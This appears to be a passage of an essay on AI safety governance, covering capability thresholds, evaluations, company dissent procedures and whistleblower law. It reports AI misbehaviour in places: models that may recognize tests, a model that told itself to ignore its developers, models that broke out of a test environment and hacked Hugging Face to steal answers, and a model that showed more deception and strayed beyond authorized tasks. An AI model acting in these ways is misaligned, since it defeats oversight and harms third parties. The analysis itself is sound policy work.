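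Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has tried to write down in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, consisted of "if-then" commitments. If a model crossed a capability threshold, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, the company would have to introduce stricter safeguards. This was about as close as any AI company had come to a codified technical standard for catastrophic risks.

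In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0 of the policy and admitted that the thresholds had been far more ambiguous than it expected. Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the science of testing models was not good enough to show whether they had passed it. Anthropic called this the "zone of ambiguity" and used biology as its example. Claude models passed most of the biology tests that Anthropic could run quickly, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either.

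Anthropic settled the matter internally through the burden of proof. Since October 2024, its policy had required a positive case that a model was far enough from a threshold, so uncertainty counted against the model. Anthropic turned on its stricter safeguards in May 2025 without having shown that they were necessary. But it had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, and uncertainty about whether a model had crossed one was a weak argument for doing so.

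### A trial with 153 novices

The obvious way out of the zone is to test whether AI helps people in a laboratory. Anthropic said it had supported an extensive trial of this kind, with ambiguous results. Six days earlier, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) had reported the largest such trial so far.

Researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to work through tasks that stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a harmless virus. Half the participants could use the internet, and the rest could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

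Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. The AI group did better at growing cells (69% succeeded, compared with 55%), and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

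A manager who wanted to release a model could cite the 4 and the 5, and a dissenter could cite the 21 steps out of 22. The trial was too small to settle the disagreement. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing the core tasks, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates. The experts and skilled forecasters they consulted also expected higher rates, predicting that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would finish.

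Tests done at a desk give a very different impression. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of novices solving biology problems on computers, found that AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%. Both results can be right, since knowing what to do is only part of being able to do it. But a company that used only one of these studies would judge its model's danger very differently depending on which one it used.

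None of this is trans-science in Weinberg's sense. A trial that could reliably detect a doubling of the 6.6% success rate would need roughly 600 people, which is expensive but feasible. Time is the harder problem, because the trial ended in August 2025 and the results came out in February 2026, when the companies already had better models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the results as a worst case. And no ethical experiment can test the last steps, in which someone makes and uses a weapon.

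Even a perfect trial would not settle what counts as crossing the threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets the relevant threshold at a model that can "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use such weapons, but it does not quantify "significantly". If the word meant doubling their chances, the pooled estimate would fall below the threshold, but the interval would include values on both sides of it.

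A reviewer could settle disputes about safeguards much more easily than disputes about hazards. Anthropic has committed to keeping its classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous requests, at least as robust as its first ones. Whether they are running is a question of conformity to that commitment, and sometimes they are not. A security blog's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company had disclosed a gap in its classifiers that lasted eleven months before anyone noticed. An engineer who suspected the gap could have proved it from the company's records without taking a position on how dangerous the models were.

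### Information security

Reviewers have more standards and tests to rely on for security than for any other hazard. The research organization RAND has defined five security levels for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The levels range from stopping amateurs to stopping the most capable governments. A reviewer can check who has access to the weights and how the company controls software updates, and can hire people to try to break in. Testers know when they have broken in, so they mostly avoid Collins's regress. A failed attack is weaker evidence, because a more skilled attacker might succeed.

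Experts disagree about how hard governments will try to steal a model. This affects which security level a company should aim for, but they can still agree on which level the company has reached.

RAND's levels don't bind anyone. Anthropic's policy recommends that the whole industry reach roughly the fourth level for the policy's more dangerous thresholds, but the company says it cannot commit to following those recommendations on its own. A dissenter who showed that Anthropic fell short of the fourth level would be in much the same position as Troy Pruett at Palo Verde, who proved that the NRC's staff had departed from guidance they were free to depart from. Anthropic quotes RAND's view that the fifth level is "currently not possible", so making that level a condition of release would give any dissenter a veto.

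### Misalignment

A model is misaligned if it pursues goals its developers did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that misalignment is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The argument is a chain of claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that severe unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely. Some of the support comes from deliberately training models to be misaligned, which is the calibration method of Weber's critics. One listed limitation is that models may recognize when they are being tested more often than the company believes. If they do, good behavior in a test is poor evidence of good behavior elsewhere.

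Reviewers can check some parts of this. They can see whether the company monitors what its models do internally, plant harmful actions to measure how many the monitoring catches, and look for gaps in the reasoning. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is an outside review done for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The reviewers had only the company's internal report, so they could assess its argument but not rerun its tests.

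They can't measure the conclusion. Anthropic moved its estimate of this risk from "very low" to "low" between its first two risk reports. A researcher who thought the risk was "moderate" could not point to a quantity that the company had got wrong. The third premise is most convincing here, because people disagree both about the danger and about whether the tests for it work.

### Automated AI research

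Anthropic has a numerical threshold for the danger that AI will speed up its own development. Under version 3.4 of its policy, one year must bring as much progress as two years would have brought without much help from AI. If models normally became 9 times more capable in a year, by some measure of computing power and efficiency combined, they would have to become 81 times more capable to meet the threshold. It must also be plausible that AI is responsible for much of the doubled pace, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

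A codified threshold should, in principle, turn a dispute about a hazard into a dispute about conformity, such as whether a wall is 20 mm thick. In August 2026, Anthropic said in a public report that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version conceded the true figure could plausibly be above 2, and that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low but says the models might already have crossed the threshold.

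That review was part of a larger assessment, for which METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR estimated scores on a combined index of benchmarks were rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speedup.

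People drew different conclusions from this. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thought the threshold had already been crossed. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Anthropic had told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, was more suspicious and noted that the report came out shortly before Anthropic's stock market listing.

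Most readers could not settle the experts' disagreement for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. It adds that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so full access did not remove the uncertainty.

This is the inspector's problem with a reading of exactly 20.0 mm, except that the measurement here is far less accurate. The number was still useful because it gave METR a definite claim to check, and METR could say publicly that the company might be on the wrong side of it.

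The experts' record on these questions should make a panel careful about deferring to anyone's confidence. The forecasters in the biology trial expected far more benefit from AI than Hong and colleagues found. In AI research, experts underestimated the speedup. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

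### Writing standards now or waiting

The third premise is therefore mostly true for misalignment but mostly false for information security and biological safeguards, where a reviewer can already check a great deal. For automated research and the danger of biological misuse itself, people know roughly what they want to measure but can't yet measure it well or quickly enough. Whether to write a technical standard now depends partly on which of these hazards it would cover.

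One reason to start now is that the same disputes keep coming back. Kaplow argues on economic grounds for writing a rule when similar cases recur, and AI companies release new models every few months. Another reason is that companies currently write the thresholds and can change them. Anthropic revised its test for automated research in April 2026 and again in July, when its models were getting close to meeting it. The July revision clarified that steady overall progress does not meet the threshold, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI. Anthropic had a sensible reason, since it wants the threshold to detect runaway acceleration, and it published the change. But nobody outside Anthropic had to approve it, whereas Palo Verde's owner had to ask the NRC before running a reactor past its 10-day limit.

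If Christiano is even roughly right about timing, a standard that takes ten years to write would arrive far too late, and the code for steel-concrete walls took nearly that long. People who disagree with him may still support some of the same requirements. Narayanan thinks regulators should focus on the point where AI could build its successors without human involvement, because people could lose control then. The case for requiring human checks in that process would not depend on whose forecast is correct.

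The main reason to wait is that an early standard may lock in the wrong test. For example, the 2023 version of Anthropic's policy called for stricter safeguards if a model could copy itself and survive on its own. A year later the company decided that the abilities it had described did not warrant them. It also dropped its requirement for tests chosen in advance, saying that such tests can miss new risks or set off false alarms, and that its best tests change too often. An AI company has an obvious interest in flexible rules, but the biology studies also support waiting. If a regulator had made the computer-based problems the official test in 2025, it might have restricted models that gave novices little help in the laboratory. Had it chosen the laboratory trial instead, it might have relied on results from old models to clear later and much stronger ones.

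A fixed test for misalignment would also give developers a strong incentive to train models to pass it, and a model that had learned to recognize the test could pass without being any safer. For now, a requirement to calibrate tests on planted flaws and publish the failures is easier to defend than a required passing score. Security controls and working classifiers are better candidates for binding rules, because a company that meets an outdated security rule has usually still made theft harder.

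An expiry date would limit the damage from a bad test, if regulators kept to it. The NRC's old limits on fuel cladding were still in force twelve years after the agency proposed replacing them.

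## What AI companies' dissent channels can decide today

Anthropic and OpenAI both have written procedures for staff to object to a safety decision. Both forbid retaliation, and both accept anonymous reports, which the NRC does not. Whether these channels can settle a technical dispute depends on what staff may file, who decides, what that person compares the objection with, and where the filer can go next.

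### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lets employees who think the company has broken it send a noncompliance report to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who carries out the policy, or to at least one executive who does not report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. The company must investigate promptly, correct any confirmed breach, and document its findings. The board gets quarterly updates, even on unfounded reports, and prompt notice of any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk.

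This is close to a formal dissent mechanism, but it covers only one subject. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, noted that an earlier version of the reporting policy was explicitly not a complete whistleblowing policy, because Anthropic handled other misconduct separately. For technical dissent, the bigger limit is that the employee has to allege a breach. An employee who believes that Anthropic is fully following its policy, but that the policy is dangerously weak, has no breach to report.

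Disputes over whether a company followed its own policy suit this channel well. In October 2024, Anthropic listed several ways it had fallen short of the first version of its policy. It had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. Some tests had left out basic techniques for getting a model to show its full ability, such as having it reason step by step. In one field, the company had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold safety buffer mentioned in the policy. Staff could have proved the missed deadline from the dates alone. Anthropic responded by extending the interval to six months, so that rushing would not make later tests worse. That may have been sensible, but a reactor's owner can't respond to a missed deadline by extending it.

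Disputes about whether the policy applies go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, whose duties include "making judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". The same officer approves releases, proposes changes to the policy and receives noncompliance reports. Since early 2026, staff have also been able to ask informally whether something would be a breach, which clears up honest confusion with little effort. But an employee who rejects the officer's reading has no equivalent of the NRC's independent panel.

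Staff raise objections about the hazards themselves through a different procedure. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models. Its specialists write a draft, and the company asks other staff to look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer read the report and this feedback, then decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release. They then send the report, their decision and the feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that chooses some of Anthropic's directors.

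The people who made the final decision to launch *Challenger* did not know that Thiokol's engineers still objected. Anthropic's procedure should prevent that, since the feedback reaches the chief executive before the decision and the board soon after it. But under the scaling policy, a researcher who writes that a model may be hiding its abilities has no right to a reasoned reply or an appeal. The trust can request an outside review. The board and the trust must also approve the report if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that other companies' models pose anyway. Otherwise, they learn of the decision after the chief executive has made it.

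It is also unclear what standard the chief executive would use to judge such an objection. Anthropic recommends that AI developers make a "strong argument" that, for example, their systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, which is better for a dissenter than the rule John Ma faced by the end of his case. But nobody has defined "strong", and Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment. It would like outside bodies to judge these arguments eventually.

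About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewers do not consider whether the decisions were right, so a Risk Report with a badly mistaken conclusion could pass if the required people had read it in the required order.

### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lets staff object to much more. Employees, interns and contractors can raise any good-faith concern that the company's technology could harm customers, other people or society. The examples include weak safeguards, gaps in alignment work and new risks from new abilities, so staff don't have to show that the company broke a rule. Like the NRC, OpenAI wants people to start with ordinary discussion. If that fails or they are uncomfortable with it, they can go to the Compliance team.

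OpenAI's compliance team consults subject experts to find out whether the right people are making the decision, or have made it, with enough information. The team may conclude that they are, or pass the matter to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or a board committee. It doesn't decide whether the concern is correct, and OpenAI states that the process "is not considered a formal investigation". Robert Califf took a similar approach at the FDA when he checked how Janet Woodcock had reached her decision and deferred to her on the science.

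Someone who reports misconduct gets far more attention. OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days and checks for conflicts of interest before assigning an investigator, who collects documents and interviews the people involved. The person who made the report should normally get an update within 30 days. Misconduct includes intentional violations of OpenAI's AI safety policies, so a researcher can get an investigation if a manager knowingly skips a required test. But if the researcher thinks the required test is worthless, Compliance only checks that suitable people made the decision.

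OpenAI says that people can disagree about AI safety in good faith, so not every concern will be resolved to the employee's satisfaction. In effect, the company has accepted that adjudicating dissent requires a codified standard. It investigates when it has a rule to check the facts against, and otherwise makes sure the right people hear the objection.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from several parts of the company, recommends what safeguards an advanced model needs. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. An NRC panel's recommendations don't bind the office director either, but the director must explain the decision to the person who dissented, which OpenAI's concerns policy doesn't require.

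OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is voluntary. To meet its legal obligations in California and the European Union, the company wrote a separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sorts dangerous abilities into tiers. OpenAI sets performance levels for its tests in advance, but a model that reaches them has not necessarily reached the tier. The final determination is a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. Disputing that judgment is much more like disputing whether a temperature is "acceptably low" than whether it exceeds 2,200 °F.

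The tiers for loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model, are mostly still exploratory. A model in the top tier is stealthy enough that monitoring can't reliably show whether it is evading control. Evaluators could demonstrate this by planting misbehavior that the monitors miss, but a lack of alerts alone wouldn't prove whether the model belongs in that tier.

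Even so, a dissenter could use parts of this framework. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule that out, which puts the burden of proof on those who think the model is safe. When the company accepts a risk, it documents its justification and foreseeable conditions under which that justification might stop holding. Suppose it accepts a model's risk on the condition that the model has no internet access, and a researcher then finds that the model does have access. The researcher can show that the justification has failed without estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

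It's harder to tell when safeguards are good enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 critique, approved of the general direction of the safeguards against misuse but found it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

In September 2026, OpenAI added a narrower procedure for deciding whether to tell the public about a model's misbehavior. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that any employee may flag a case for the safety and alignment teams to review. OpenAI intends to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12, and complex cases will take longer. An employee who wants a case published but is overruled can take it to senior leadership.

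OpenAI announced this procedure along with six incidents. In one, an unreleased model wrote instructions into summaries of its own work, including directions to ignore messages from its developers. Experts could argue for months about how dangerous that is, but OpenAI doesn't need them to agree before it publishes, because the new procedure favors disclosure when an incident's significance is uncertain. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the industry has no shared framework with explicit disclosure standards. OpenAI could still set up a way to handle these disputes by choosing a narrow question, whether to publish, and deciding in advance what to do when the answer is uncertain.

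### Four objections to one release

If a researcher at either company objects to releasing a new model, what happens next depends on which of four objections they raise.

| The researcher's objection | Kind of dispute | At Anthropic | At OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A required safeguard was switched off for a week | Conformity | The company investigates and documents its findings | The company investigates if someone broke a policy intentionally; otherwise Compliance reviews the concern |
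| The model fits the wording of a danger threshold | Applicability | The Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the wording | The Safety Advisory Group advises and leadership decides |
| The threshold is too high | Adequacy | The chief executive and the officer can propose a change, which the board must approve | Compliance can pass the concern to the advisory group, which can propose a change |
| The model is hiding dangerous abilities | Hazard | Feedback on the Risk Report goes to the chief executive and the officer, then to the board and trust | Compliance checks that the right people have enough information |

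The companies' channels work best for the first objection and offer little for the last. That fits the argument that people need a standard to settle a dispute. But under the NRC's procedure for differing professional opinions, someone with any of these objections could get a decision with reasons. The filer at Grand Gulf thought an event was more dangerous than its rating. The filer lost, but a panel examined the argument and explained why it preferred another method. Anthropic and OpenAI could offer the same kind of review without first agreeing on how to measure a model's hidden abilities.

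### Did OpenAI's models reach "Critical" in July?

In July 2026, an incident involving two OpenAI models unexpectedly tested the company's own standard for cyberattacks. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, reports that the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model were taking a cybersecurity test in a closed environment. They exploited a previously unknown software flaw to break out, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers.

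OpenAI calls its highest threshold for cyber capability Critical. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways for a model to meet it. The model can find unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected critical systems and develop working attacks on them without human help. Or it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a well-protected target from start to finish, given only a general goal. Nolan reports that OpenAI had promised to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

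Tyler Johnson, founder of the AI watchdog group the Midas Project, thought that on a plain reading the models had met the threshold. They had worked independently over a weekend, tried different ways into Hugging Face, and combined several unknown flaws. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, thought the same about the unreleased model. But Johnson also saw room for dispute, because the flaws may not have included the most severe kind, such as one that gives an attacker control of the core of a computer's operating system. When Nolan asked OpenAI whether the models were Critical, a spokesperson did not answer but promised a technical report after a review.

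This dispute is mainly about applicability, because everyone accepts that the models broke in. Johnson's doubt affects only the first way of meeting the threshold. For the second, a reviewer would need to ask whether Hugging Face was well protected and whether the attack was novel, not how severe the flaws are. Security experts with the attack's records could make a reasonable attempt at answering both questions. They would still have to decide what "novel" means, much as FAA managers had to decide what "minimize" meant.

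In February, critics had already accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards against misalignment that its framework promised for models with strong hacking abilities. According to Nolan, OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only if a model had such abilities "in conjunction with" the ability to work independently for long periods, which it said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown. The written framework gave critics a definite basis for their complaint, but OpenAI decided how to interpret it.

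OpenAI acted much faster on Astra, an upcoming model that had no part in the Hugging Face incident. On August 7, after a few days of tests, it announced that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that by September 1 the company had gathered more evidence and decided that Astra met the threshold. Astra was the first model it had placed at that level, so it had not placed either of the July models there.

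The burden of proof seems to explain much of the difference. OpenAI asked whether it could rule out the Critical level for Astra and acted when it couldn't, while outside critics were trying to show that the July models had definitely reached that level. If OpenAI had asked whether it could rule out Critical for the unreleased July model, it would have had trouble defending a yes after the model spent a weekend hacking unassisted.

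According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold while it did smaller ones. This was a real sacrifice, but OpenAI did not stop all model development.

OpenAI also introduced a rule for when its automated monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary. The company alerts its safety, security and research teams, who should pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The alarm therefore works something like a temporary veto. A researcher's objection has no comparable effect under the concerns policy, which doesn't require anyone to pause work while Compliance looks into it. A temporary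 veto is easier to accept when the teams can inspect the model's actions and quickly resume work, but a researcher's doubt about a whole release could take months to resolve.

A dissenter who wanted to rely on the Critical threshold would also have to keep up with changes to it. In August, OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. The *Financial Times* also reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks, in July, but the company denied this (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

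Days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic had argued that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Both companies could have been right, since their models and controls differed, but there was no common requirement to check them against. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the pause. If he is right, staff had some influence because the company needed them, but this kind of bargaining works much better for people who are hard to replace.

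### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Reuters reported in late September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the model showed more deception and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

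OpenAI held back a flagship model because of its results on alignment tests, even though misalignment is where the third premise is most convincing. A company can reject a model for deceiving people more than the last one did without knowing how much deception is acceptable. Such a comparison can support a decision even while experts disagree about the chance of a catastrophe. It would not help if the earlier model was already too dangerous, or if every new model were slightly better at hiding its deception.

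Bad test results are also easier to act on than good ones. Testers who catch a model deceiving them have definite evidence of deception, but a model may pass only because it recognized the test. A researcher who wanted to stop GPT-6.1 Astra could have pointed to its test results. A researcher who distrusts a model with excellent results has to argue that the tests don't work, and the Frontier Governance Framework sets no passing score for alignment that would settle the argument.

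OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally this would become a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The company doubts that it can yet make such arguments as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new complexity. It is working on a framework to codify the practice and has offered, in a separate policy statement, to develop voluntary standards with other companies. Requiring a safety case would be a procedural standard that gives dissenters specific claims to challenge, but someone would still have to decide whether a challenge succeeded.

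### What the law adds

A company can promise not to punish dissenters and then punish them anyway. AIWI points out that internal policies create enforceable rights only if they do so explicitly and the employment contract doesn't take those rights away. American technology companies commonly reserve the power to dismiss employees at will. Someone who loses their job after filing an objection may therefore need to rely on a law.

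Since January 2026, California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has protected employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents from retaliation. To qualify, they must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

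A court can apply this test without deciding whether the danger is real. The court decides whether a reasonable person with the employee's evidence could have reached the same conclusion. Paul Christiano and Arvind Narayanan could disagree about the chance of an AI takeover and still agree that a researcher who had seen a model disable its monitoring had reasonable cause for concern. A general fear of advanced AI would probably not be "specific" enough.

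SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that only certain employees can use it to report catastrophic risks, although all employees can most likely use it to report violations of the law. The company must give whoever files a report monthly updates on its investigation and response. That is more than OpenAI promises in its own policy for safety concerns, but the updates need not include a reasoned decision on the technical question.

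The law contains no equivalent of the 2,200 °F limit, but it does make some of the companies' own rules enforceable. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, so staff can report a broken commitment as a violation. Whether they can do so depends largely on which document contains the commitment. OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework for this purpose, not the Preparedness Framework. Anthropic also addresses SB 53's specific requirements in compliance frameworks separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy.

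OpenAI promises in its Preparedness Framework to halt the development of Critical models. The Frontier Governance Framework defines its top cyber tier in nearly the same way, but it mainly commits OpenAI not to deploy a model if the remaining risk is unacceptable. An employee who thinks OpenAI should have stopped developing a model may therefore find it hard to show that the company broke SB 53, even if it plainly broke its voluntary promise.

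The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, comes closer to addressing dissent directly. Signatories agree to promote a healthy risk culture. Signs of such a culture include staff being able to challenge decisions about systemic risk, risk assessors having enough independence, and anonymous surveys finding that people are comfortable raising concerns. But the Code lets signatories define their own risk tiers and decide which risks are acceptable, so a company could allow staff to challenge its decisions and still reject every challenge without giving a good technical reason.

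European whistleblower law gives some extra protection to people who dispute whether a rule applies. According to the European appendix to OpenAI's concerns policy, this protection covers good-faith reports of possible breaches of EU law even when the meaning of that law is uncertain. An employee can therefore be wrong about what the law requires and still be protected.

In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and Center for AI Policy's *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* urges Congress to pass it. The bill would protect people who report lawbreaking or a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger from AI, but it would not create a standard for deciding whether they are right. If Congress does not pass it before the new Congress begins in January 2027, a sponsor will have to reintroduce it.

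The White House may have more effect on how companies decide these disputes. Reuters reported on December 3, 2026, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Internal controls usually govern who must check and approve a decision, so these will probably be procedural standards, not technical limits on what a model may do. They could still require a named executive to answer each safety objection in writing. An auditor could check for these answers without knowing whether the objections were correct.

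## Whether protected dissent turns into noise or vetoes

An auditor could confirm that a company answers every safety objection in writing and still not know whether the answers change anything. The argument's fourth premise predicts that without a codified technical standard, managers will either stop acting on dissent or give in to it.

Protected dissent becomes noise when managers dismiss correct objections because they can't tell them from mistaken ones. It becomes a veto when mistaken objections stop decisions as easily as correct ones do. Managers who ignore more objections will face fewer vetoes but miss more correct warnings, and heeding more objections has the reverse effect. To reduce both problems at once, somebody has to get better at telling which objections are right, and a technical standard ought to help with that.

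### An invented agency

Most objections can be mistaken even when nobody is careless or acting in bad faith. Suppose a hypothetical agency makes 1,000 decisions a year, of which 20 are seriously flawed. If staff object to 60% of the flawed decisions and 5% of the sound ones, they file 12 correct objections and 49 mistaken ones. About four out of five objections are wrong because sound decisions are so much more common than flawed ones.

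The agency sends every objection to a panel. A panel with a good standard might judge 90% of objections correctly. It would uphold about 11 correct objections and 5 mistaken ones, so 69% of the objections it upheld would be right. A panel without a standard might judge only 65% correctly, and 31% of the objections it upheld would be right.

| | Act on every objection | Panel that is 90% correct | Panel that is 65% correct |
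|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed decisions stopped | 12 | 11 | 8 |
| Sound decisions stopped | 49 | 5 | 17 |
| Share of stops that were right | 20% | 69% | 31% |
| Flawed decisions that go ahead | 8 | 9 | 12 |

Managers would often be mistaken to ignore a panel, even one whose upheld objections are wrong more than two-thirds of the time. The weaker panel stops about 2.2 sound decisions for each flawed one, so heeding it is worthwhile whenever a seriously flawed decision causes more than 2.2 times the loss of delaying a sound one. Even with no panel, the ratio is only about four. Launching *Challenger* killed seven people and destroyed a shuttle, and waiting for a warmer day would have caused a small fraction of that loss. A high rate of false alarms is therefore a poor reason to ignore dissent about catastrophic risks, unless acting on it is also extremely expensive.

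The results also depend on how often the agency makes flawed decisions. If 200 of its 1,000 decisions were flawed, the same staff would file 120 correct objections and 40 mistaken ones, and even with the weaker panel, 85% of upheld objections would be correct. An organization in a young field may make more bad decisions than a nuclear regulator, in which case it could get more useful dissent from equally fallible people.

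Dissent becomes a veto when an objection alone can stop a decision. Suppose ten reviewers can each block a decision, and each has an independent 5% chance of objecting to a sound one. At least one of them will object to a sound decision 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%, of the time. They would catch almost every flawed decision, but they would also stop about 390 sound ones a year. Now suppose a decision stops only if a panel upholds an objection. If the panel's errors are also independent, the 90% panel would stop about 5% of sound decisions and the 65% panel about 16%, so even the weaker panel would prevent more than half of the unnecessary stops.

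Real reviewers are not independent, because they share training, data and tests. If all ten made exactly the same mistakes, they would stop only 5% of sound decisions but miss 40% of the flawed ones. The model also treats every flaw as equally serious and every objection as simply right or wrong, which doesn't fit the case of John Ma, who improved the AP1000's wall but lost his main point. Staff also change their behavior over time. People whose objections have no effect may stop filing, and those who find that threatening to file gets results may do it more often. Nobody can measure the 60% or the 5% in a real agency, because that would require knowing which decisions were flawed.

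### How much dissent managers actually get

NRC staff use the agency's formal dissent procedures about ten times a year or fewer, so volume alone should not turn their dissent into noise. The NRC's *Improving Oversight and Inspection Programs* (2025), a report to Congress, counts 63 differing professional opinions since 2008, which is fewer than four a year. Outsiders bring the agency far more concerns. In 2022 it received 29 allegations about the two new AP1000 reactors at Vogtle alone, according to the NRC's *Reactor Allegations by CY Received* (2026).

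So few filings could mean staff settle most disagreements by talking, or that they are afraid to file. Either way, NRC managers have time to read every filing. If they dismiss good objections, it must be for some reason other than being overwhelmed.

Corporate hotlines handle many more reports. NAVEX, which runs hotlines for thousands of organizations, reported a median of 1.57 reports per 100 employees in 2023, with investigators substantiating about 45%. At those rates, a company with 5,000 employees would get around 80 reports a year and confirm about 35. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch, in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), analyzed more than a million reports from NAVEX's records of US public companies. Companies whose employees used the hotline more later had fewer lawsuits and smaller settlements. This may be partly because well-run companies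 encourage reporting, but the finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that managers stop listening as reports increase.

The fourth premise still has a good defense, because hotline reports are mostly about misconduct, such as harassment, fraud or a conflict of interest. An investigator can check these reports against a company policy or a law, and the 45% could be that high because such rules exist. Hotlines show that organizations can handle many reports, but they provide little evidence about disputes over hazards.

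### Screening by safety significance

The NRC wants to spend less time on dissents that don't matter much. Its new process uses an analysis tool to rate each one as low, medium or high in significance. According to the NRC's report to Congress, issues rated high go to other agency processes, such as one for urgent safety problems. Reviewers examine issues rated medium for possible violations or gaps in the regulations or guidance. The agency documents issues rated low and closes them with no further action.

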